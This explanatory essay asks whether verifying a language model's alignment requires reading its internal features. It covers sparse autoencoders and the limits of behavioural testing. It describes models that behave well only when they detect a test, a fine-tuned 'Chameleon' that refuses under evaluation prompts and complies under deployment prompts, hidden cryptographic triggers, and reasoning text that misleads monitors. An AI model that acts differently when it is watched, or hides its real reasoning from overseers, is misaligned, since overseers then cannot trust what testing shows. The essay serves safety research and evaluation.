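# Is reading a model's internal features necessary to verify its alignment?

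## What it means to read a model's features and to verify its alignment

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are neural networks. These programs turn text into numbers, pass the numbers through many layers of arithmetic and turn the result back into text. Developers use a training procedure that adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network predicts text well and does well on the tasks they reward. Because nobody designed the network's inner steps, developers have to find out after training whether it is aligned, that is, whether it pursues the aims they intended and no others.

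Researchers can watch what a model does, and they can look inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the internal mechanisms that produce it. Much of the field's recent work looks for "features", internal patterns that represent concepts people can recognise. Some researchers hold that verifying a model's alignment requires reading these features. Others think that evidence from outside the model can provide much of the evidence needed, that other kinds of internal evidence can be used instead, or that no existing method can verify alignment at all. The survey lists when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems.

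### Activations, features and superposition

For each piece of text it processes, a language model computes a list of numbers at every layer, called the activation at that layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies small models, whose activations have 512 or 1,024 entries. Large models have longer activations. In many layers each entry is the output of one artificial neuron, so the natural way to read an activation would be neuron by neuron.

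Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly fails. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A reader learns very little from seeing that neuron activate.

Researchers therefore look instead for features, which are patterns in the activations, usually directions, that they take to stand for single concepts. On this picture, an activation is the sum of the direction for "French" multiplied by how strongly the text is French, the direction for "legal language" multiplied by how strongly the text resembles legal language, and so on. The definition of a feature is less settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three: any function of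 the input, a property that humans understand, or a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. It tentatively uses the third. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still finds no satisfying formal definition, and researchers dispute whether features are real parts of a network or a convenient description of it.

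The neuron that responds to Korean and to HTTP requests has a likely explanation in superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. A small case, adapted from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows how that is possible. Take an activation with only two entries, and three concepts to store in it: French, law and sport. Give each concept an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

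French = (1, 0)  law = (−0.5, 0.87)  sport = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept back, we multiply the activation by that concept's arrow, entry by entry, and add up the products to get a score. We then replace any negative score with zero, an operation called ReLU that many networks also use.

| Concepts in the text | Activation | Scores (French, law, sport) | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
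| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French, with a little law (0.4) | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| French, law and sport | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None of them | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, the reading is exact, so two numbers can represent three concepts. When two are present at full strength, the reading identifies the right ones but gets their strengths wrong. The reading misses the faint trace of law in the third row, although a better decoder could recover it, because French alone could not produce the activation (0.8, 0.35). When all three concepts are present in equal strength, their arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

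The arrangement works because most concepts are absent from most texts. If each of the three turns up independently in one text out of a hundred, two or more of them coincide in only about three texts in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off when they trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with a few thousand entries could in principle hold many more concepts than it has entries, with little interference between any two.

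### How researchers find and label features

Unlike in the example with three arrows, nobody knows the directions in a trained model in advance, or how many there are. Researchers most often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on a large collection of the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list z of non-negative strengths, one for each candidate feature. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a rebuilt activation x̂. The list is much longer than the activation. For example, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

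Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs to make the following quantity as small as possible, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same two-part design:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. It ties the list of features to what the model computed. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Every active entry increases this penalty, so training favours lists in which a few entries account for each activation.

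The toy case shows why both terms matter. Suppose a text is only about law, so its activation is (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder whose directions point straight left and straight up can rebuild this perfectly with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which sum to 1.37. One that has found the law arrow can do so with a single strength of 1. Both have zero reconstruction error, so only the penalty favours the second. Training no longer favours the law arrow if λ is zero, but if λ is very high, the autoencoder drops faint concepts and rebuilds activations badly. Even at moderate values, the penalty shrinks the strengths of features that really are present. With λ at 0.1, the strength for "law" that minimises the total loss in this example is 0.95 rather than 1. Newer designs avoid this, for instance by fixing the number of active entries and keeping only the largest.

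The lists have become very long. Shi and colleagues cite one for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million are ever active. They prefer to call the entries "latents" rather than "features", because the method is supposed to establish whether an entry matches one of the model's own features.

Training an autoencoder yields directions without labels, and language models now write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second language model 40 short excerpts with the activating words marked, and it wrote a brief description to serve as the label. To score the label, they gave a language model only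 the description and a mixture of excerpts, and measured how well it picked out those where the feature was active. One feature responded to phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "circle back", and its label describes movement or change, often a return or reversal. They put the cost of writing labels at about $200 per million features.

A feature's label is a hypothesis that can be scored, and scores vary. Cunningham and colleagues scored labels by how well a language model could use them to predict a feature's activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 means the label is no help. Among the first five features in one of their lists, "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Labels also depend on the excerpts used to write them. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest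 examples tend to be precise but miss the weaker cases, while labels written from the whole range of examples can be too vague to mean much. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an AI agent that improved on one-shot labels by proposing competing descriptions of a feature and testing them against one another on prompts designed to compare them.

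In feature-level reading, a researcher runs text through the model, breaks the activations into labelled features and draws conclusions from which ones are active. If a feature labelled "deceiving the user" is strongly active while the model writes a reassuring progress report, the researcher has a reason to distrust the report even if nothing in its wording looks suspicious.

Two other techniques work on activations without needing such a list. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one concept chosen in advance. They collect texts with and without the concept, record the activations and fit a weighted sum that tells the two groups apart. A good probe shows that the information is present but, as Shi and colleagues point out, not that the model uses it. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations, or remove one, and compare the model's behaviour before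 and after. The direction may come from an autoencoder, a probe or another source. In the toy case, adding the law arrow to a purely French text turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.87), the activation of a text that is both French and legal. The best-known demonstration is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

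All of these methods give white-box evidence, which is evidence that uses a model's weights or activations, whether or not the method identifies features. Black-box evidence comes from inputs and outputs alone. The written reasoning that many models produce before they answer is black-box evidence, because it is output text and not a record of the model's activations.

### What it would mean to verify alignment

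Verifying a model's alignment means gathering evidence that justifies a stated degree of confidence that the model will not pursue unintended aims, including in untested situations. People use "verify" for at least three different achievements, which require very different evidence.

One confirmed case is enough to show that a model has a flaw. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, in which one team deliberately gave a model an alignment problem and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. Multiple teams succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because what it shows depends on how good the search was.

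Bounding the probability of a flaw means setting an upper limit on how likely it still is after testing. Suppose a model misbehaves in some unknown fraction of cases, and testers draw 3,000 at random and see no misbehaviour. If the true fraction were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be just under 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fraction is below 0.1%, but only for cases like the ones they drew, and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

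A search for flaws can also yield a probability that a model is flawed, if researchers know the search's hit rate, the share of flawed models it catches. For example, if one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and an inspection catches 90% of flawed models and never raises a false alarm, then a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being flawed. Researchers measure hit rates on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. But the 1% also depends on the assumption that one model in ten is flawed, and nobody knows the actual proportion for real models.

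Proving that a model has no hidden aim means proving something about every situation it could meet. Testing a sample of situations can't do this. It would take something like a mathematical proof, or an understanding of the mechanism complete enough to rule out a hidden aim. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses a comparably strict standard, under which a hypothesis about a model's alignment is verifiable by a testing procedure only if no other hypothesis would produce the same distribution of observations. Practical standards tend to be looser. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) tentatively takes "highly reliable" to mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, which falls short of proof.

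"Aligned" is also ambiguous. It can describe a model's disposition, meaning that the model would behave acceptably in every situation it might meet, whatever goes on inside it. It can also describe the model's internal aims, the outcomes its computation works towards. Suppose two models keep a company's accounts honestly in every situation that will ever arise. One works towards accurate accounts, while the other works towards staying in service, and honest accounts happen always to serve that end. The two models are equally aligned in disposition, but only the first is aligned in its aims.

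Each hypothesis in Santos-Grueiro's framework describes a disposition, meaning how a model would act across all possible interactions, and leaves open what produces those actions. Nanda mentions both thoughts and actions, distinguishing whether a model is thinking misaligned thoughts from whether it is knowingly taking high-stakes actions against what people want. Defining alignment by dispositions or by aims changes what a test is evidence for. Tests sample a disposition directly, and the difficulty is the situations they don't cover. Even a complete record of behaviour, however, is only indirect evidence of a model's aims. Verification as defined above covers some of both, because an unintended aim matters in practice when it would lead to different actions from the intended one.

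### Three strengths of the thesis

The weakest version of the claim that people must look inside a model is that white-box evidence helps. Potts (2025) takes roughly this view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large, diverse teams attacking it from the outside. He would also invest in interpretability, both to support that testing and to prepare for when the testing starts to fail. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) also presents interpretability as a complement to behavioural methods, but with more urgency, because it predicts that strategies relying on behavioural feedback alone will become less and less sufficient. *The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) accepts that mechanistic evidence can matter for safe deployment and objects only to making it the deciding requirement.

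A stronger version is that some white-box evidence is necessary, meaning that no amount of outside evidence justifies enough confidence without it. Santos-Grueiro reaches this conclusion, arguing that if a model can change its behaviour in response to signs that it is being tested, verification requires information beyond inputs and outputs. The claim leaves open the form of that information, which might come from a probe or from a measurement that nobody has yet invented.

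The strongest version of the claim is that feature-level reading is necessary. People must be able to break a model's activations into concepts they understand and see which ones are active. Some would add that people must also be able to edit those concepts, to check that the labels are right. Nanda used to hold a similar view, that interpretability is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but has given it up. He first directed his criticism of that view at Amodei's essay, then added a correction, because Amodei calls interpretability a realistic path, not the only one. Amodei does say that dealing with alignment risks will require seeing inside models much more clearly than is possible today. The "MRI for AI" he hopes for grows out of work on features and the circuits that connect them.

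Written out as an argument, the strongest version has three premises:

1. Behaviour in tests cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that hides its aims.
2. No other outside evidence closes the gap.
3. Internal evidence must come in the form of readable features.

Therefore, feature-level reading is necessary to verify that a model is aligned.

The premise about tests rests on the worry that a deceptive model could pass them. Amodei compares testing for deceit by looking at behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answers may teach the questioner something but nobody would rely on them. A forum post, *The limits of black box evaluations*, describes a hypothetical model that checks whether an input belongs to the test set and, if it does, hands it to a separate component that returns the expected answer. The test results then describe only that component. FAR.AI's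 deception team (2026) concludes in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that evaluations cannot be trusted to reflect a model's true dispositions until somebody can reliably detect deception.

Premise 2 covers everything else an observer can do without examining the model's internals. That includes reading its written reasoning, asking many copies the same question and comparing their answers, and staging situations that tempt it to misbehave while it appears to be unobserved. According to the premise, these methods leave too much unknown to verify the model's alignment, even if they provide some evidence.

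The claim that verification requires readable features, and not just some form of internal evidence, needs its own justification, and the literature suggests one. A probe detects a concept that somebody thought to look for, but a model may have an unintended aim that nobody anticipated. Sharkey and colleagues argue on similar grounds that understanding a network requires methods for uncovering concepts that researchers don't already know, since models often solve problems in ways that humans do not. The whole argument also assumes that a deceptive system could say whatever its overseers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda spells out this assumption when describing a view he no longer holds.

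The first two premises together support the claim that some white-box evidence is necessary, and only the third makes this a claim about features. Someone could reject premise 3 and still think that developers must look inside their models, or reject premise 2 and still think that looking inside is useful. "Verify" can mean finding flaws, bounding the probability of a flaw, or proving that there isn't one. The argument concerns the last two senses, since nobody disputes that tests find flaws.

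Even if verifying alignment requires reading a model's features, current methods may not do it well enough. In that case, nobody can currently verify that an advanced model is aligned. Reading features could instead be quite useful without being necessary. The two essays also disagree about how reliable interpretability will become. Amodei would bet strongly that within five to ten years of his writing it will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, and he gives 2027 as Anthropic's target for reliably detecting most model problems. Nanda expects neither interpretability nor black-box methods to offer a highly reliable safeguard against superintelligence without a substantial breakthrough, and he would use both.

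## Why good behaviour in tests may not show alignment

Most flaws in a model appear whether or not it is being tested. A model that is bad at long division makes mistakes about as often in a test as in ordinary use, so a few hundred problems give a fair estimate of its error rate. But according to premise 1, good behaviour in tests cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that hides its aims.

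### The argument from deceit

In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei says that developers do look for deceit by interacting with their models, but that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence because deceit is what they are trying to find. He compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists. A clean test result supports the claim that a model is aligned only to the extent that a misaligned model would probably have produced a different result. A model that can't do long division can't get the sums right just for a test, but a model that is good at deceiving its overseers can give the answers an honest model would give. Testers learn less from a clean result when the model is better at deceit.

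Developers reward models for behaving well during training, and a model that only appears aligned may earn the same rewards as one that is. Amodei therefore compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training so that they can check what a model has learned. Behaviour can't serve as this check because training has already shaped it, but he argues that internal readings can, as long as developers don't train on them too. Even consulting the readings often during a single training run gradually makes them less independent of training.

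Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world settings. Experiments had produced models that lied, but researchers had guided their training somewhat artificially. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's pre-release alignment evaluations. He also reports that when Anthropic's interpretability researchers altered a test model's internal state to make it believe it was not being evaluated, the model became more misaligned.

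Whether a model notices a test matters less than whether noticing changes its behaviour, since a model could notice every test and act no differently. In Anthropic's experiment, the belief that it was being tested changed how at least one model behaved. Amodei concludes that testing before release becomes "much more uncertain", which is a weaker claim than saying it is worthless.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

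Santos-Grueiro turns the worry into a statistical problem, namely what a tester can infer about a model from a limited record of its behaviour.

The framework defines an evaluation regime, E, as any finite testing procedure, such as a benchmark or a team of people trying to provoke bad behaviour. The tester sends messages, the model replies, and the record of the exchange is a history. The procedure can reach only a finite part, H_E, of the set of all possible histories, H.

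A hypothesis θ about the model's alignment specifies a policy, π_θ(a | h, z), for how the model would act after every history, tested or not. The policy gives the probability that the model takes action a after history h, given further information z. Here z is the evaluation-awareness signal, which is anything available to the model that is correlated with being tested, such as a safety notice at the top of the prompt or a formatting style that benchmarks tend to share. A statistical tendency to act differently on benchmark-like prompts is enough for z to affect the model's actions, even if the model isn't certain it is being tested and has no thought like "this is a test".

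Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under E if every possible set of test results has the same probability under both. The indistinguishability set of the true hypothesis contains every hypothesis equivalent to it. Testing can narrow the candidates down to this set but no further, so a hypothesis meets Santos-Grueiro's strict standard of verifiability only if the set has one member.

Theorem 1 has three assumptions:

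1. The tester observes behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
2. The possible policies include some that respond to z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree on every history in H_E and disagree on some history outside it.

It follows that no test using E can tell θ from θ′. The proof multiplies out the probability of a test record. For a history with observations o₁, o₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, that probability is

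P_θ(h) = Σ_z P(z | E) × Π_i [ P(o_i | h_{i−1}) × π_θ(a_i | h_{i−1}, o_i, z) ]

The square brackets contain the chance of the tester's next message and the chance of the model's reply to it. The formula multiplies these over all the turns and averages over the values that z takes during testing. The tester's messages follow the same protocol whichever hypothesis is true, and by assumption 3 the replies have the same probabilities too. Every test record is therefore exactly as likely under θ′ as under θ, so collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help distinguish them.

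The conclusion nearly restates assumption 3, since a tester can't separate two hypotheses that agree on everything the tester can see. The proof doesn't need evaluation awareness, because two hypotheses can differ in a single untested situation. But evaluation awareness makes assumption 3 credible where it would otherwise look far-fetched, in cases where the tests cover the same tasks as real use and the model still acts differently. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional and illustrative, not as a universal impossibility result, and does not claim that testing is useless or that a compliant model is probably deceptive.

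Under the theorem's assumptions, behaviour cannot prove that a model has no hidden aim, because some misaligned θ′ always fits the observed behaviour. The theorem also doesn't show how likely θ′ is, so it doesn't rule out the more practical goal of bounding the probability of a flaw.

Two policies that look equivalent in tests can behave very differently in deployment, as a simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows. Agents cross a ten-by-ten grid that contains deadly lava. Visible guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but appear only half the time in simulated deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 runs in the test layouts, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

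In this case, a tester who removed the guardrails from half the layouts would catch the second agent within a few runs. The theorem holds E fixed, but real testers can change it. Each change shrinks the indistinguishability set, but the set may still have more than one member as long as some histories remain untested.

### A model trained to switch

Santos-Grueiro also trained a language model, called the Chameleon, to follow a policy of this kind. It started as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. The training data paired each user prompt with two system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), one signalling evaluation and the other deployment. The correct output was a label meaning "refuse" under the evaluation prompt and "comply" under the deployment prompt. After a single pass through about 1,500 examples, the model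 chose the right label every time on new user prompts with the system prompts from training.

The model no longer switched reliably between refusing under evaluation and complying under deployment when the system prompts were reworded. Santos-Grueiro tested 2,880 cases in which the system prompt kept its meaning but lost its familiar wording, half of them signalling evaluation and half deployment. The model gave the right label in 15.9% of them, and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. The valid labels were "refuse" 458 times under evaluation prompts and 501 times under deployment prompts, and "comply" only once. Santos-Grueiro treats the drop from 100% to 15.9% as a measure of how much testing leaves unknown about the model's policy. But much of the drop comes from broken formatting. About four in five of the failures had no valid label, so they are weak evidence about which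 policy the model had selected.

The experiment shows that a model can perform perfectly on one fixed test and behave differently elsewhere, and that training a model to do this takes few resources. However, the Chameleon is a poor example of a deceptive model. It output its current mode before giving its label, and rewording the prompts, an ordinary black-box technique, was enough to show that something was wrong with it.

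The theorem depends on policies being expressive. Santos-Grueiro accepts that testing could in principle identify a policy from a very restricted class, such as one that can't represent context, but language models are not restricted in that way. A more serious doubt is whether ordinary training would ever produce a policy that switches its behaviour with context, since training might favour simpler policies that behave the same everywhere. Santos-Grueiro answers that standard fine-tuning on a small dataset easily produced the Chameleon, and that developers therefore can't rely on a bias towards simplicity to exclude such policies. But only a policy that switches could have fitted that dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when developers reward good behaviour throughout.

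### How many tests it takes

Suppose a misaligned model recognises each test with probability d, behaves well whenever it does, and misbehaves whenever it doesn't. If the tests are independent, it passes all n with probability dⁿ. The table gives the result for 500 tests. The third column assumes that one in ten of the models tested is misaligned and that aligned models always pass.

| Chance of recognising each test (d) | Chance of a clean record over 500 tests | Chance that a model with a clean record is misaligned | Tests needed to catch the model 95% of the time |
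|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 0.07% | about 300 |
| 0.999 | 61% | 6% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | no number is enough |

The strength of a clean record as evidence depends on the expected number of tests the model fails to recognise, n(1 − d). A clean record is strong evidence if that number is well above three, and nearly worthless if it is well below one. With 500 tests and d = 0.99, testing works very well even though the model recognises almost every test, because it can be expected not to recognise five, and one is enough to expose it. At d = 0.999 the expected number is half a test, and a clean record lowers the tester's suspicion only from 10% to about 6%, while at d = 1 it doesn't lower it at all.

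The example assumes that the model misbehaves every time it fails to recognise a test, which makes misbehaviour easier to detect. A model might instead misbehave in only one in ten of these cases. With d = 0.99, its chance of behaving well on any one test is then 1 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999, and its chance of passing all 500 tests rises from 0.7% to 61%.

It is also generous to assume that the model recognises each test independently of the others. Suppose that all the tests share one giveaway, such as the same fictional company, and that there is a 99% chance the model has learned to spot it. The model still recognises 99% of tests on average, but it recognises either all of them or none, so its chance of a clean record stays at 99% however many tests of the same kind the tester adds.

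False alarms work in the tester's favour. A model so suspicious that it takes 99.9% of real conversations for tests will also misbehave in only one real conversation in a thousand. The danger lies in the difference between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on it:

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

Here V is the largest difference, between tests and real use, in the probability of any kind of action. I(Z; R) is the mutual information between the cues the model sees and the setting it is in, or how much the cues reveal about whether this is a test. If they reveal nothing, V is zero and the model behaves in use as it did in testing. If tests and real use are equally likely, cues that fully identify the setting carry about 0.69 units of information (in natural logarithms). But even cues that carry only 0.005 units, less than 1% of that, allow a difference of ten percentage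 points.

Srivastava (2026) applies the same arithmetic to estimates of risk in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. Let ε be the chance that a test input triggers the bad behaviour, δ the chance that an input in real use does, and L the extra harm when it happens, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random tests, any method of estimating the risk in real use must have an average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe. If half of all real inputs trigger the behaviour, L is 1 and ε is 0.001, the minimum error is about 7.6 percentage points after 500 tests and about 0.6 points after 3,000.

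Testers can choose each prompt based on the last answer instead of sampling at random. Srivastava proves that this doesn't help in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered among the inputs as if at random, so m attempts find one with probability at most mε. A trigger can also depend on a secret. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a problem that nobody can solve without a certain key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester without the key has no realistic chance of triggering the misbehaviour, so d is effectively 1.

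These are worst cases by design, and Srivastava cautions that they don't imply typical trained models contain such triggers. The cryptographic case is more like sabotage by someone who holds the key than like an aim a model picks up in training. A model that learned by itself to tell real use from testing would have to rely on cues present in real use, which testers can try to copy.

### More realistic tests

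The obvious answer to premise 1 is to copy those cues. The table shows that this can help a lot even if it rarely fools the model. Lowering d from 0.999 to 0.99 cuts the chance that a misaligned model passes all 500 tests from 61% to under 1%.

However, nobody knows the value of d for a misaligned model that hasn't been found yet. Developers can look for signs that a model recognises tests, but a model that hides its aims may also hide those signs. The value of d can also rise as models become more capable, so tests that were realistic enough for one model may not be for its successor.

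Researchers also can't stage some situations. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, points out in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that language models have never held power over humanity, so no safety test has examined what they would do with it. Researchers can only simulate such control and hope that the results carry over. A model that would misbehave only if it had that power could behave well in tests without recognising them as tests. It would only need to detect that it lacked the power, which would be true throughout testing.

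### If alignment is only a disposition

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that it concerns hidden aims. If alignment is just a disposition to behave acceptably, the theorem shows only that tests do not cover every situation. The two models that keep honest accounts for different reasons would then be equally aligned, and we would learn nothing more about their alignment by reading their internal features.

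Srivastava gives an example in which the only problem is that the tests cover too few of the conditions found in use. Engineers test a self-driving car on trips that include very little snow, and a buyer in a snowy region then drives it in snow nearly every day. No deception is involved, but the same formulas describe the car and the scheming model, with snow as the trigger. Santos-Grueiro's theorem also applies regardless of motive. It covers both models that depend on test cues because they are fragile and models that exploit those cues to serve another objective, since the two behave the same way during the test.

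The objection is right that the theorem doesn't require hidden aims, so the theorem can't be evidence that models have them. The objection also points towards a different remedy, since engineers fix the car by testing it in snow, without reading any of its internal features.

A tester can add snow to a test but cannot create a test in which the model is not being tested. If a model behaves differently outside tests, testing itself excludes the situations that matter, and the tester can at best imitate them. Monitoring the model in real use does sample those situations, but the first failure then happens in the world, which may be acceptable if it is a rude reply but not if it is a catastrophe. Treating alignment as a disposition therefore replaces a question about the model's aims with one about whether the tests cover enough situations, and that coverage is hardest to achieve in the case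 premise 1 describes.

### Finite evidence of every kind

Arvan thinks this problem affects interpretability as well as tests. He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. All the evidence from before that date fits both rules. The date has now passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. Studying a model's internals doesn't solve the problem, he argues, because researchers can only do so in a tiny share of the situations the model could face. He concludes in Scientific American that safe behaviour can only come from the kinds of policing, deterrence and social practice that people use on one another.

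If he is right, premise 1 is true but doesn't help the case for reading features, because evidence from features has the same gap. But his argument would also count against every law of physics, since each has rivals that fit all past observations and depart from it next year. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this puzzle about induction famous, and engineers rely on physical laws despite it. The likelihood of misalignment also depends on how probable it is that training would produce each rule, so an endless supply of misaligned rules doesn't show that misalignment is likely.

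This reply supports behavioural testing as much as it supports interpretability. If we can reasonably dismiss the possibility that a model will change its behaviour on an arbitrary date, because nothing in training would favour that, then a long record of good behaviour is some evidence of alignment. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Training might favour this, because a model that behaves well only under observation can earn every reward that training offers. Amodei's argument from deceit therefore has a specific reason behind it that the general argument from finite evidence lacks.

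Internal evidence has one advantage in principle. A model's weights are finite and its developers have all of them, so whatever would make the model change its behaviour in some future situation must already be in those weights. Amodei compares the model to a clockwork watch that ticks normally but will break down next month. Someone who opens it may find the weak part.

Feature-level reading, as researchers now practise it, does not fully expose a model's mechanism. It misses the features behind a hidden switch in behaviour if they stay inactive on every text that researchers run through the model. Anyone who rejects behavioural tests because a finite sample can't rule out such a switch should hold samples of activations to the same standard. Nanda has described the failure to do so as an isolated demand for rigour.

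Srivastava does prove a result in favour of internal evidence, using a probe that detects whether the trigger condition is present. If the probe is right 90% of the time both when the condition is present and when it is absent, about 62,000 samples from real use and as many from testing are enough to estimate the risk in use to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. But the theorem assumes the inspector has samples from real use, which the black-box tester doesn't get. A tester who had them could average the harm in the model's outputs, which the probe method also has to measure, and by a standard bound would need only about 740 samples. The advantage in this comparison therefore comes from access to real situations, not from the probe.

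### Safety without a verdict on the model

Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher at Princeton, told VentureBeat in response to Amodei's 2025 essay that "interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient" for making sure models behave safely. He said many of the most effective safety techniques, such as filtering a model's responses after it has written them, don't involve looking inside the model. He values interpretability as one tool among several, alongside filters, verifiers and human-centred design.

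Kapoor also warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, a paper on software in general, argues that people can always understand software at a higher level, through its design and purpose. This argument fits a payroll program better than a language model, whose inner steps nobody designed. But Kapoor's main point still applies to language models, because his test is whether a technology performs reliably under real conditions.

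This reflects a wider view, which Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan defend in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), that safety is not something a model has by itself. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. Kapoor told VentureBeat that a model's power depends on the interfaces people give it. A reply to the first essay, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), agrees that some safeguards belong in the surrounding system but argues that others belong in the model.

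Kapoor asks whether people can use a system safely, whereas premise 1 concerns whether the model inside it is aligned. A bank that requires two signatures on a large payment doesn't have to verify every clerk's motives. Similarly, someone can accept that tests never show a model to be aligned and still think it safe to use, provided that the safeguards around it would hold if it were misaligned.

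Filters have an advantage over tests because they examine what the model produces in actual use, so a model can't get past them by behaving well only when it is being tested. However, a filter can only block harm that it recognises. It may well block instructions for making a weapon, but it is much less likely to catch a small, deliberate weakness in ten thousand lines of otherwise good code. People will depend on filters in such cases more often as they hand over more work that they can't check themselves.

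## Whether written reasoning and better tests can fill the gap

A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, is the most promising candidate for closing the gap that tests leave. If a model writes before coding that it will leave out a check because reviewers rarely look there, a filter is much more likely to find that one deliberate weakness in ten thousand lines of code. According to Premise 2, neither the chain of thought nor any other outside evidence can close the gap.

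### Why written reasoning is evidence, and when it isn't

A language model's layers limit how many steps it can carry out in sequence for each token it writes. When a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back before it can continue. A model planning to sabotage a large program would need to work out which files matter, what reviewers check and how to make the change look innocent. If that takes more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write some of the plan as text.

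A model doesn't need to write down anything it can work out in a single pass, and the text it writes anyway may have little to do with how it reached its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how testers asked the model which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to write about anything else in its reasoning. The model wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

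This kind of mismatch can occur without anyone asking for it. In a set of health questions, OpenAI changes the prompt and checks whether a monitor, a second model that reads the reasoning, can detect that the change influenced the answer. The change shifts Astra's answers, but its reasoning contains what looks like an independent rationale. Someone who read only the reasoning would believe the wrong explanation, even if nothing was deliberately hidden.

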